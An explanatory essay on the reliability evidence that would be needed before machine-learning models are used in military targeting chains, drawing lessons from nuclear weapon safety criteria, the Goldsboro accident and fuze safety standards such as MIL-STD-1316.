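# What reliability evidence would justify machine learning components in lethal decision chains

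## Learned models, weapons and what counts as a failure

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. With older methods, a programmer who wanted software to find missile launchers in satellite pictures would write rules about shapes and shadows. With machine learning, engineers collect thousands of pictures that people have labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a program, usually a neural network, until its answers mostly match the labels. The resulting program is called a learned model. Nobody writes its rules, and often nobody can work them out by inspecting the model. Armed forces already use such models to sort imagery and suggest targets.

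Designers of nuclear warheads and of munition fuzes (the devices that control when a munition explodes) have long worked to published limits on accidental detonation, some as strict as one in a million or one in a billion. Those limits do not cover the chance that a weapon works perfectly but hits the wrong target, which is the main danger when a learned model helps decide who or what to attack. Before setting a limit for such a model, one has to establish what the model does and which of its mistakes count as failures.

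### From detection to detonation

A lethal decision chain is the series of steps from noticing something to attacking it: detect, identify, choose, approve, fire and detonate. The US Department of Defense's targeting doctrine, *JP 3-60* (2018), divides the process slightly differently, into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

In the find step, for example, a sensor picks up a truck that may be a mobile missile launcher, and analysts judge whether it deserves a closer look. In the fix step they turn more sensors on it to establish what and where it is. The doctrine's term for the result is positive identification, and it comes well before anyone decides to shoot. They then track the truck, and if they lose it they will probably have to repeat the fix step. Most of the judgement happens in the target step. Staff check the truck against the commander's objectives, the law of war and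 the rules of engagement, estimate the harm to people and property nearby, and pick a weapon. Someone with the required authority then approves the attack. In the engage step the order goes to a unit, and checks on the truck's identity continue while the attack is under way. The fuze sets off the warhead. Afterwards analysts assess the damage, and a confirmed miss may lead to a second attack.

The chain can be much shorter when one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon. The doctrine then allows find and fix to happen almost together, followed by "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". So the number of people who might catch a misidentified truck varies a good deal between attacks.

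Learned models can be used at almost any point in the decision chain. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, software that gathers sensor data for targeting staff. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) studied its use in US Army exercises, where computer vision algorithms highlighted images for analysts to review and the software then sent strike requests up the chain of command for approval. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes decision-support software that now reaches further along the chain, reporting likely threats and their priority and suggesting which unit should attack. Once a person approves, Maven automatically transfers the target data and the fire order to the artillery.

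| Role of the model | What it produces | What stands between a mistake and an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging | A marked patch of an image | An analyst has to identify the object |
| Identifying | A label, such as "launcher" | An analyst can check the label, and staff still validate the target |
| Ranking | An order of priority | Staff validate each target, though objects low on the list may get no look at all |
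| Recommending an attack | A target paired with a unit and weapon | Somebody's approval |
| Starting an attack | A command to fire | Nothing, or an operator quick enough to stop it |

Only the last row of the table describes an autonomous weapon as US policy defines it. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, but its software may find, track, identify and rank the candidates, and even time the shot. A model could therefore perform nearly all the functions in the table inside a weapon that the policy counts as semi-autonomous.

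Autonomy and learning are also separate properties. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems of the 1980s could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically when operators switched that mode on, and these ran on expert systems, which follow rules written by people. A learned model that only flags images uses newer technology but has much less authority.

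The role matters because it determines how much harm a mistake can do before somebody stops it. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, distinguishes a human "in the loop", whose approval the machine waits for, from one "on the loop", who watches and can intervene, and one "out of the loop", who can do neither in time. His measure of damage potential combines the hazard of the task with the delay between the start of a failure and its correction. By that measure, a person in the loop is valuable even if he or she cannot prevent the first error, because he or she can prevent later ones. Scharre adds that the approver needs enough information to make a real decision. Faster targeting would make this condition harder to meet. Probasco reports that army leaders hope Maven will let firing units make a thousand decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. If a cell of twenty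 people shared that load equally, and each decision needed only one of them, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

### Attacking wrongly and failing to attack

A model that helps select targets can lead to an attack on something that nobody should have attacked, or it can miss something that its users needed to hit. For a given model, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.

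In an invented example, a model examines 1,000 trucks, 50 of which are launchers. It gives each truck a score between 0 and 1 and flags those that score above a threshold its users choose. With a strict threshold, it flags 35 launchers and 5 ordinary trucks, missing 15 launchers. With a looser one, it flags 47 launchers and 60 ordinary trucks, missing 3 launchers. Because ordinary trucks far outnumber launchers, more than half of the flags at the looser threshold are wrong, even though the model wrongly flags only about 6 per cent of ordinary trucks.

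A better sensor or a longer look can reduce both errors at once, so the trade-off between them is only a tendency. But a mobile launcher may be gone in minutes, which limits how long a look can last. The targeting doctrine directs commanders to balance the threat from an urgent target against the risk of friendly fire and collateral damage, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give each.

A useless weapon that never fires would meet any numerical limit on wrongful attacks. The Department of Defense directive addresses this in its definition of failure, under which minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It expressly rejects the reading that the safest weapon is one that never engages. Missing a target can also cause harm, since an air defence crew that holds fire on a real incoming missile may lose the people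 it was there to protect.

### Why a reliable weapon may be unsafe

Nuclear weapons designers face a severe version of the same two errors. A US warhead must always detonate on its intended target when the President authorises it and must never detonate otherwise. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US government's Nuclear Matters Handbook, treats these requirements as separate properties, reliability and safety. Reliability is the probability that the weapon performs as its designers intended, and the military needs it in the conditions expected in wartime. Safety concerns how the weapon fails, so a warhead that a fire permanently disables is still safe, though no longer reliable. The weapon must remain safe in wartime conditions and also in a truck crash, a lightning strike or a shipboard fire, where nobody expects it to keep working.

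Fuze engineers make the same separation in their documents. *Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington, 2024), a briefing by a US Army fuze engineer, assigns the probability of intended function to reliability analysis and the probability of unintended function to the fault tree. A fault tree is a diagram used to compute the chance of an accident from the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Redington describes it as "not concerned with functioning as intended".

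Accuracy, the usual score for a learned model, is a reliability figure and does not distinguish between kinds of error. Two models can both label 99 per cent of vehicles correctly when one model's errors are overlooked launchers and the other's are ambulances labelled as launchers. Learned models also lack warheads' helpful tendency to do nothing when they fail. An ordinary image classifier returns a label for every picture it receives, including pictures unlike any in its training. Scharre describes a 2015 experiment in which neural networks that generally identified objects about as well as people did also labelled static and wavy lines as animals or other objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. Those models were far weaker than current ones, so the result is poor evidence about how often a present-day system would do this. It does show that high accuracy on normal pictures does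 not guarantee sensible behaviour on abnormal ones, so each needs its own evidence.

### One in ten thousand of what?

A model's failure probability depends on whether it is measured per vehicle, per hour or per day. If a model wrongly labels one in every 10,000 civilian vehicles as a target and examines 1,000 civilian vehicles an hour, the chance of at least one wrong label in an hour is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,000, or about 10 per cent. Over a full day of 24,000 vehicles, it is about 91 per cent.

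Published limits on weapon failure always specify a unit. The strictest nuclear limit applies per weapon lifetime, and another applies per accident. The second assumes an accident has already happened, so it doesn't show how often accidents occur. For a targeting model, the unit could be, for example, the object examined, the recommendation, the attack or the campaign. Unless the unit is specified, no test can refute the figure.

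The arithmetic also assumes that errors are independent, but a learned model's errors may well cluster. A model that mistakes one type of bus for a launcher may do so whenever that type of bus drives past, and Scharre notes that a software flaw in one weapon is likely to be present in every identical copy. The average error rate can therefore look low even when many failures happen at once.

### What the number depends on

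Even when its unit is fixed, a failure probability depends on both the model and the setting. The operational profile is the list of situations a system will meet in use, each weighted by how often it will occur. Suppose a model errs once per 1,000 vehicles in clear weather and once per 20 in snow. The same model's overall error rate is about 1 in 670 where it snows one day in a hundred, and about 1 in 170 where it snows one day in ten. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) warns that new autonomous technologies will bring "unpredictable, constantly changing operational profiles". If that is right, the weights are partly guesswork.

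Engineers call it distribution shift when the situations a model meets in use differ from those in training or testing. Soldiers told Probasco of a mild case in the Maven exercises, where the weather changed and an algorithm's performance dropped. They noticed the drop and worked with the developers, who were at hand, to improve the algorithm. In war, the enemy has good reason to cause such shifts on purpose, and the directive on autonomous weapons lists decoys, spoofing and unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of failure. It also requires monitoring for changes in the environment and in the data a fielded weapon receives.

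Testing also adds uncertainty, because a model that passes 100 trials without a failure can still have a true failure probability above zero. A model that fails 3 times in 100 on average would pass all 100 trials about one time in twenty. Testers therefore report a confidence bound, the highest failure probability still compatible with the results at a stated level of confidence. For 100 trials without a failure, the bound is about 3 in 100 at 95 per cent confidence, and it holds only if the trials resemble the operational profile.

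No single test settles these questions, so engineers in safety-critical fields often write an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in stated conditions. It includes test results, design analysis, limits on where and when people may use the system, and reasons for believing that the tests resemble the use. A reader can then challenge the weakest step in the argument. Redington's closing remark about fuzes, that safety will depend on the quality of the assumptions in the analysis, applies to any assurance case.

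### The failure that the limits leave out

The main nuclear limits concern premature detonation, meaning detonation before the weapon has received the signals that enable it. The fuze limits that Redington lists cover the period from before launch to safe separation, the point at which the munition is far enough away that its explosion no longer endangers the people who fired it. Both sets of limits address detonations that nobody commanded or that happen too close to the weapon's own side. "Target detection" also has a narrow meaning in this field. *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems* (Ostar-Exel and Picinic, 2026) defines it as sensing the point in space or time at which the munition should detonate, which does not include identifying whether the object there is a launcher or a bus.

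People made that mistake long before learned models. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite the NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. In both cases forces released weapons deliberately, but at the wrong place, so even a perfect fuze would not have prevented the mistake.

Officials recognise the hazard. Slides on unmanned-system safety from NDIA, a US defence industry association, list inadvertent firing and erroneous target discrimination as separate concerns. The Department of Defense guide also has a separate precept for each. Designers should "prevent" unintended firing, but should "minimize the potential" for firing on a friendly or unintended target. Neither precept gives a figure. The directive on autonomous weapons calls the second failure unintended engagement, and its definition gives no figure either.

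Anyone can recognise a premature detonation, because it is a physical event, but whether an engagement was unintended depends on what somebody meant to do. Suppose a model labels a family's truck as a launcher and an officer, trusting the label, approves the strike. The more sensible reading is that the engagement was unintended, because the officer meant to attack a launcher and did not. The directive tends to support this reading, since it includes human error and faulty human-machine interaction among the causes of failure. On a literal reading, however, the engagement was intended, because the officer meant to hit that truck. If only attacks that nobody approved count as failures, a model that recommends targets can be wrong every day and still have no recorded failures.

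## Nuclear weapons: how a one-in-a-billion claim is supported

An accidental nuclear detonation is much easier to recognise than an unintended engagement, and since 1968 US weapon designers have had numerical limits on the probability of such a detonation. Carl Walske set out these limits in March and April of that year as chair of the Pentagon committee that passed military requirements to the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency responsible for building the weapons. Engineers still call them the Walske criteria, and the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) reproduces his wording.

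| Limit | When it applies | Highest allowed probability |
|---|---|---|
| Normal environments | Expected storage and operation, before the weapon receives the signal that prepares it for arming | One in a billion per weapon lifetime |
| Abnormal environments | Accidents such as fires and crashes, before the same signal | One in a million per accident or exposure |
| One-point safety | The weapon's ordinary high explosive begins to detonate at any single point | One in a million per such event |

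The first two limits apply to premature nuclear detonation caused by component malfunctions. Under the third, a nuclear yield counts as a failure if it exceeds the energy of four pounds of TNT. A crash or fire may set off the high explosive at one spot, and Walske required the nuclear design itself to keep the yield below that level without an added safety device.

A weapon should still work fully after exposure to a "normal" environment. The Department of Defense gives the example of a container falling two inches. In an "abnormal" environment, the weapon only has to stay safe. None of the limits covers the decision to launch, which falls under separate rules on AI.

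Walske's units ended much confusion. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* explains that some agencies in the 1960s calculated the chance of a detonation once an accident had happened, while others also counted the chance of the accident. A stated probability might cover one weapon or the whole stockpile, over a year or a lifetime. People who agreed about a design could therefore disagree about whether it met its requirement.

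### What accident rate would the public accept?

In 1955 an Army office tried to work out how many accidental nuclear explosions the country could tolerate. Its analysts gave each major US natural disaster of the previous fifty years an equivalent nuclear yield, based on the deaths and damage it had caused, and plotted how often disasters of each size had struck. They reasoned that since the nation had survived these disasters, it could survive nuclear accidents at a similar rate. For peacetime they proposed rates about a tenth as high. The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957) reproduces the proposed rates, from which the last column below is derived.

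| Explosive yield | Acceptable accidents per year in peacetime | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 megatons | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 to 10 megatons | 1 in 20,000 | 0.05% |
| 100 to 1,000 kilotons | 1 in 3,300 | 0.3% |
| 10 to 100 kilotons | 1 in 500 | 2% |
| 1 to 10 kilotons | 1 in 125 | 8% |
| 0.1 to 1 kiloton | 1 in 20 | 39% |

The bottom row would have allowed roughly a two-in-five chance of a small nuclear explosion every decade. The 1957 report called that too lax and tightened the limit. It also questioned the comparison with disasters, because people treat earthquakes as tragic but unavoidable, whereas they would probably blame the military and its scientists for a nuclear accident.

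Hellman, in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, finds the work sloppy. Assuming natural disasters kill about 500 Americans a year, he calculates that the top row makes sense only if one explosion would kill 50 million people. That figure is probably ten times too high, because he compared the full disaster toll with peacetime rates that the 1957 report puts at about a tenth of the disaster rate. Five million deaths is at least conceivable for a very large bomb on a very large city. The correction does not affect his more basic objection to using natural disasters as a measure of tolerable nuclear risk.

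The 1957 report converts an acceptable national accident rate into a limit for each weapon, which a designer can use. It multiplies the acceptable accidents per year by the years a weapon spends in the stockpile, then divides by the number of weapons. For a hypothetical stockpile of 2,000 weapons in the 10-to-100-kiloton range, each kept for ten years, the limit is 0.002 × 10 ÷ 2,000, or one in 100,000 per weapon lifetime. The report recommends a stricter design goal of one in 10 million from all causes. If that would make a weapon militarily unusable, the fallback for larger weapons in a ready condition, including those loaded on aircraft, is one in 50,000. The Project published these proposals to stimulate discussion and did not adopt them as policy.

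The same report warns that such numbers leave out human error. Based on what it calls "educated guesses", it puts the risk from human error at ten times the risk from component failure. Walske's 1968 wording covers only component malfunctions, so if the guess were right, a weapon that just met his one-in-a-billion limit would have a total risk of about eleven in a billion. Later official versions, such as the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2009), keep the figures but drop the phrase about component malfunctions, which makes the requirement broader and harder to demonstrate.

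Walske's reasons for choosing one in a million and one in a billion are less clear. *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (National Security Archive, 2014) summarises an internal history that describes the goal of the late 1960s as an annual risk of no more than one in a million for an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more. Both limits fit that goal. If each of ten thousand weapons has a one-in-a-billion risk over its lifetime, the total risk is one in 100,000 per lifetime, or one in a million per year if a lifetime is ten years. The United States also recorded 32 nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1980, about one a year, so a risk of one in a million per accident also comes to about one in a million per year. This may be a coincidence, as the published extracts from Walske's memos contain no derivation.

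### Goldsboro and the burned components

With early US weapons, crews could keep the nuclear material apart from the rest of the bomb until shortly before use. A crash could not cause a nuclear explosion while the two were separate. In the late 1950s designers moved to sealed weapons, which already contained the material. These were quicker to use, but their safety depended on switches and other devices.

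Officials were very confident in those devices. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of accidental detonation a "negligible factor", citing the four separate control mechanisms that had to operate first, according to documents in the National Security Archive. An officer who briefed President Eisenhower that year said the probability "approaches zero".

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and its two hydrogen bombs fell. One landed by parachute with little damage. According to Weaver, the breakup and fall had damaged or activated three of its four safety mechanisms, and only a switch still set to "safe" prevented a detonation. Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia National Laboratories, concluded in a 1969 review, made public in 2013, that one simple switch "stood between the United States and a major catastrophe"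 (KVPR, 2013).

The Goldsboro accident refuted the argument that relied on having four safety mechanisms. If each mechanism failed in one accident in a thousand, and the failures were independent, all four would fail in one accident in a trillion. But a single event at Goldsboro defeated three of them, so the real protection was one switch, which on this assumption had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. Jones had reason to think the switch was less reliable than that, because he knew of other weapons that had flown with it enabled because of shorted wires or human error. In the second Goldsboro bomb, the impact moved the corresponding switch to "armed" but also broke it.

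The last safeguard worked, and designers include several because they expect some to fail. But a device that senses only motion or altitude cannot easily distinguish an accidental fall from a deliberate drop, so the other safeguards did not fail by chance, and any similar accident could defeat them again.

Sandia's safety engineers then began testing what components did in fires and crashes. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) recounts that earlier designers had assumed, without technical evidence, that certain kinds of damage would disable a weapon. In the tests, damaged parts sometimes made new connections and let energy reach places the designers had meant to keep it out of. The engineers filled a "burned board room" with the charred hardware and showed it to Sandia's managers and visiting Pentagon officials. Goldsboro had already discredited the multiplication,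 and the burned parts discredited the figures that went into it, because nobody could say how even a single safeguard would behave in a fire.

The discovery did not lead to quick repairs. In a formal review of the stockpile in the mid-1970s, reviewers could not predict when certain accidents would cause a detonation, or even show how unsafe a given weapon was. The National Security Archive records that senior officials chose more studies and gradual improvement, reasoning that no accidental detonation had ever occurred.

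### Why the accident record could not settle it

The accident record was weak evidence, because at 95 per cent confidence, 32 accidents without a detonation are compatible with a detonation probability as high as 9 per cent per accident. Supporting a probability of one in a million in the same way would take about three million accidents without a detonation. The 32 accidents were also not repeated trials of the same system, since weapon designs changed over the thirty years and in several of the early accidents the nuclear material was absent or stored separately.

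Donnell argues that engineers cannot "test in" safety. Realistic accident tests destroy the hardware at great expense, and some would need facilities that don't exist. Even many tests would cover only the accidents that someone chose to stage. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, adds that directly verifying a one-in-a-million safeguard would take tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, more than the laboratories would ever build for the weapons themselves. The standard calculation puts the number higher, at about three million failure-free trials.

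### Designing for the accident nobody planned

In the early 1970s Sandia's engineers began looking for designs that would stay safe in almost any accident, including ones nobody had described in advance, instead of estimating how often each kind of accident would cause a detonation. They settled on three principles.

Isolation means using a barrier to keep any energy that could start a detonation away from the parts it could act on. An authorised user still needs a way through the barrier. Incompatibility means that the command that opens the way is unlike anything a fire, a lightning strike or a crash is likely to produce. The third principle, inoperability, covers accidents severe enough to destroy the barrier. A part essential to detonation must fail permanently before the barrier does.

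Wolfgang compares the last principle to putting a steel combination lock and an ice cream bar in the same fire. If the weapon can work only while the ice cream is intact, the fire will disable it long before the lock softens. Engineers need to know only which of the two fails first, not how hot the fire is or how often to expect one. They can establish the order from the properties of the materials and confirm it with a manageable number of tests.

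The protection is also passive, so it needs no power supply, working sensor or person to notice the danger. Donnell asks designers to keep the safety-critical features few and to make each one fail-safe and verifiable. Besides making the weapon safer, this makes the safety argument easier to check, because a reviewer can examine every part when the parts are few and simple.

The principles do not by themselves yield a probability. For that, the laboratories rely on independence, the condition that one safeguard's failure makes another's no more likely. Weaver gives the basic calculation:

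- Two safeguards that each fail once in a thousand: 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million.
- Three such safeguards: 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001, or one in a billion.

Wolfgang applies this to the Walske criteria. In normal storage all three safeguards work, which gives a probability of one in a billion per weapon lifetime. In an accident the designers assume the damage has defeated one safeguard, and the remaining two give one in a million. If a fire then grows hot enough to threaten those two, their one-in-a-thousand figures no longer hold, so the part that fails early must have disabled the weapon by then.

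Showing by testing that a failure probability is one in a thousand takes far fewer trials than showing it is one in a million, about 3,000 without a failure instead of three million. Even 3,000 destructive trials would be a great many, so the laboratories combine smaller numbers of tests with computer models and physical analysis.

### Testing the argument

Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards still depends on an untestable claim, that they fail independently. If two locks each fail once in a thousand accidents, and a tenth of each lock's failures come from a shared cause that defeats both, then both will fail in about one in 10,000 accidents, a hundred times the one-in-a-million limit. Testing either lock alone would not reveal the problem, because each would still fail once in a thousand times. Even if only one failure in a thousand had a shared cause, both locks would fail in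 about two in a million accidents, double the limit. Claiming one in a million for the pair therefore requires claiming that shared causes are rarer than one in a million, which no feasible test can show.

Elise Rowan argues in a chapter of Ahn, Davydov and colleagues' *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (2015) that links between failures can be subtle, and that some may appear only when a severe accident strains the whole system, which is when the safeguards have to work. Safeguards can also interact in unplanned ways, so adding one may create a new way for all of them to fail. The laboratories guard against this by making the safeguards simple and different from one another, so that engineers can look for shared causes by reasoning about physics. This is a good defence, but Weaver concedes that true independence becomes harder to achieve as a design grows more complex.

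Experts also misjudged the physics of nuclear weapons, even though these were among the most closely studied machines in the world. In the three years before 1990, faster computers let the laboratories simulate weapons in three dimensions for the first time. The results showed that the older two-dimensional models had been inadequate and sometimes misleading, and that for some warheads the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was greater than experts had believed.

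Designers also have to guard against accidents that nobody imagined. In December 1964 a bomber slid off an icy taxiway at an Indiana air base and caught fire, exposing its five weapons to extreme cold and then intense heat. Wolfgang writes that the original designers had not anticipated that combination. The three principles are a direct response to such cases. They reduce the need for foresight, because a part that reliably fails early in fires will do so even in a fire that nobody predicted. But designers still have to think of the kinds of damage that might reach the barrier and leave that part working. If they have considered heat, impact and stray electricity, their argument is strong for those three hazards and weaker for any others.

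### The Drell panel and the laboratories

In 1990 a panel under the physicist Sidney Drell reviewed the whole system for the House Armed Services Committee. It approved of the new safety design, which it called relatively simple and inexpensive. But it wrote that there was "nothing magic" about one in a million or one in a billion, and that it remained "physically impossible to confirm quantitatively for all contingencies" that a weapon had achieved them. It said no model could capture every detail of such complicated systems or cover every type of accident. The panel still wanted the calculations done, mainly to identify the largest risks.

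The panel was more critical of how the government applied the criteria. Twenty-two years after Walske's memos, only 52 per cent of the stockpile had the modern safety system, and the panel said the remaining weapons did not meet the criteria. Some weapons lacked the data for a credible safety analysis. Officials had raised concerns about one air-launched missile since 1974, yet it stayed on alert bombers until 1990. The panel wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that those who favour a weapon must show it is safe and cannot rely on a lack of evidence that it is dangerous. It also called for "red teams" that excluded the weapon's developers to search for dangers the designers had missed.

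Later papers by Sandia engineers come close to answering Drell, though they were not written as replies. Donnell accepts that testing cannot establish the numbers. He argues that it doesn't have to, because a design can be safe "regardless of the accident scenario" if its safety rests on basic physics and chemistry. In the process he describes, reviewers challenge the designers throughout, and the designers alone are responsible for proving the weapon safe. This is close to what the panel wanted. He also grants that some aspects of any design fall short of the perfection that the term "assured safety" implies. The Department of Energy similarly says, in its guidance on the word "prevent", that absolute assurance is rarely achievable.

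Weaver goes further, writing that a properly implemented design meets the Walske limits in any type of accident. The Department of Defense says that all US warheads now meet them. This is believable if it means that the laboratories have analysed each design against the limits and found enough independent safeguards, but Drell's objection still applies if it means that the true probability is known to be below one in a million. The physical argument gives good reason to think that a detonation is very unlikely across a wide range of accidents, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in 200,000.

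The limits are still useful on the weaker reading, because designers can see from them that they need three good safeguards rather than one, and reviewers have something definite to challenge. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because most of it is secret, so the best independent evidence is indirect. Weaver cites a 2012 workshop run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science and the Union of Concerned Scientists, where participants were generally not greatly concerned about the safety of existing warheads.

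### What carries over to a learned model

A learned model that identifies targets has a large advantage over a warhead because testing does not destroy it. Engineers can run it on a million images, and its mistakes are usually common enough to count. If it classified about 3,000 labelled civilian vehicles without an error, that would support an upper limit of one error per thousand vehicles, provided that the sample resembled the operational profile. Frequency evidence, which the nuclear engineers had to give up on, is therefore the best evidence available for a model.

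But a model also needs a lower failure probability per exposure than a warhead to cause as few failures, because it has far more chances to fail. Nuclear weapon accidents happened about once a year. A model that examines 24,000 civilian vehicles a day and mislabels one in a million will produce a wrong label about every six weeks.

Isolation carries over to machine learning better than the other two design principles. Engineers can surround a model with simple devices, such as a lock on the weapon or a control that prevents firing outside a set area, and can analyse those devices without understanding the model. These devices limit where and when a mistake can do harm, but they don't prevent an attack within that area on a bus that the model has mislabelled as a launcher.

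Incompatibility is much harder to reproduce with machine learning. A warhead's designers can choose an opening command that an accident is unlikely to produce. When a model mistakes a bus for a launcher, it outputs the same label it gives a real launcher, possibly with the same confidence. A later step in the chain cannot reject the message by its form, so it has to check the vehicle again by some other means.

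A model also has nothing like a melting point. Engineers can add a detector that shuts the model off when images look unfamiliar, and this may well help. But to match the nuclear argument, they would have to show that the detector always acts before the model goes wrong. Known physics supports that kind of claim for metal in a fire, but no comparable theory exists for large neural networks, and an enemy may be searching for images that fool the model without alerting the detector. Unlike a warhead, a model can also cause harm by shutting down.

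The remaining condition is independence, without which failure rates can't simply be multiplied as they are in the nuclear arithmetic. Two models trained on similar pictures are likely to share blind spots, and even separately written conventional programs tend to fail on the same inputs. A human check may not be independent either. Suppose that a model wrongly flags one ordinary truck in a thousand as a launcher, and that an analyst shown ordinary trucks at random would make the same mistake at the same rate. Multiplying gives one in a million. But the only ordinary trucks the analyst sees are the ones the model got wrong, which probably look most like launchers and are already labeled "launcher". If the analyst accepts one in five of those, the combined rate is one in 5,000, which is 200 times higher. The only way to learn the real figure is to test the analyst on the trucks that the model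 got wrong.

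## Fuzes: one in a million, with software assumed to fail

Engineers who design fuzes for conventional shells, bombs and missiles also work to a limit of one in a million. Their rule for software is to assume that it will fail. If that rule is sound, they could put a learned model inside a weapon without first proving anything about the model.

A fuze must keep the munition from exploding while people make, ship, store, load and launch it, then set off the warhead at the right moment. The safety and arming device prevents an early explosion. "Arming" means removing the safeguards so that a firing signal would set off the warhead, and engineers call the explosion itself "functioning." The firing signal comes from a target sensor or is triggered at a preset time or height.

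The two jobs conflict. Fowler's *Safety and Arming Device Design Principles* (1999) is a US Navy report meant to pass thirty years of experience on to new engineers. It gives typical requirements of no more than one safety failure in a million and a reliability of up to 99.5 per cent. Making the device safer does not normally make it more reliable, and the reverse is also true. Fowler therefore wants the safety device to remain a separate item, because every extra function forces designers to compromise and draws their attention away from safety. The expense of such conservative engineering is also hard to justify for parts unrelated to safety.

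### The limits, phase by phase

The US standard for fuze safety is MIL-STD-1316. Its current version, revision F, dates from August 2017, and *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F Notice 1* (2023) confirmed that it was still valid. Ostar-Exel and Picinic report that work on revision G has started. NATO's counterpart is the agreement STANAG 4187, last issued in June 2022. The two documents are closely linked because the US working group that writes MIL-STD-1316 also co-chairs the NATO team.

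Redington lists the limits for launched munitions, each a probability per fuze, and the 1998 version of the standard, *MIL-STD-1316E*, has the same figures.

| Phase | Unintended arming | Unintended functioning |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| After launch begins, before the munition leaves the tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| After it leaves the tube, before safe separation | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

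Out of a million fuzes, at most one may arm before launch, a hundred in the gun barrel and a thousand on the way to safe separation, but at most one may explode in the barrel. The arming limits presumably loosen because the safeguards must disengage as the munition leaves.

*An Overview Of The U.S. Army Fuze Safety Review Board (AFSRB)*, a 2011 briefing by the board's chairman, Janow, defines safe separation as the distance at which the launch crew has a one in 10,000 chance of being hit by a fragment that has a 50% chance of breaking bare skin.

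Under these rules, a fuze that arms too early has failed even if nothing explodes. Gladstone (2003), in *The One-in-One-Million Design Safety Requirement Revisited*, describes such limits as covering measurable precursors to injury. Engineers can count precursors before anyone gets hurt. An equivalent rule for a targeting model would count every wrong target label as a failure, even if an analyst caught it in time.

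Gladstone, presenting for Canada's defence headquarters, traced the one-in-a-million figure to the minutes of a 1965 meeting at Picatinny Arsenal, the US Army's munitions centre in New Jersey. The participants wanted a "reasonably good chance" that nobody would die in firing the entire stockpile of a munition. They calculated that two independent safeguards, each failing once in 2,500 times, would both fail only about once in five million (the exact product is one in 6.25 million). For a stockpile of a million rounds, a rate of one in five million gives an 82 per cent chance of no failure, whereas one in a million gives only 37 per cent. Whether the limit achieves the original goal therefore depends on the size of the stockpile.

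Gladstone also argues that the limit is far stricter than the risks people accept elsewhere, such as a one in 10,000 chance of dying in traffic each year. That compares a risk per fuze with a risk per year. A soldier who handled a hundred fuzes a year, each just meeting the limit, would face the same one in 10,000 chance of a failure. But Gladstone convincingly explains the strictness by noting that soldiers who can accept being shot at by an enemy will not accept injury from their own weapons.

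Some other numbers in the standard have less justification. Janow believed that one of its electrical thresholds was simply the lowest voltage everyone present could agree to, and saw no compelling reason to change it.

### How a manufacturer shows compliance

The standard requires manufacturers to calculate the failure rate for every phase and then verify it by test and analysis "to the extent practical". Fowler considers it impractical to directly verify a rate as low as one in a million. Even an excellent service record is not enough. Since 1957, the Navy had put more than 175,000 safety devices from one family into service without a safety failure. At 95 per cent confidence, that record rules out a failure rate worse than about one in 58,000. Supporting one in a million would require about 17 times as many devices without a failure. The family also included more than one design, so the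 record was not a trial of a single product.

Requiring two independent safety features makes the one-in-a-million target manageable because, as with nuclear weapons, each feature then needs a failure rate of only one in a thousand. According to Redington, fuzes of the First World War and earlier mostly relied on one safety mechanism and were prone to exploding accidentally. During the Second World War, designers began requiring two independent conditions for arming.

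Janow treats two safety features as independent only if the failure or deliberate defeat of one does not affect the other and they respond to different "environments", the physical conditions a munition meets during launch or flight. Speed and acceleration do not count as different. Where possible, the features should also respond to conditions outside the munition instead of events or signals inside it, and Janow lists the generation of a "good guidance" signal as an internal event. Fowler's reason for preferring outside conditions is that a fault inside the weapon can produce an internal signal without a launch. By the same reasoning, a learned model's target detection would be a poor basis for removing a safeguard.

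Fowler concedes that complete independence is impossible, since even two separate locks may depend on the same housing. In *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F*, a briefing on the planned changes to the standard, Janow (2012) accordingly asks designers to "minimize" the potential for common-cause failures, in which one event defeats two components.

Manufacturers present the calculation as a fault tree. According to Redington, its main purpose is to show that no single failure can defeat the design. The probabilities come from conservative engineering judgement, supplemented by software, historical documents and handbooks. MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's general standard on system safety, provides guidance on root causes. Redington does not want a good production record to improve the result, because safety should come from the design, not from inspectors catching bad parts. He also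 writes that a calculation relying on probabilities below one in a trillion "misses the point of the analysis".

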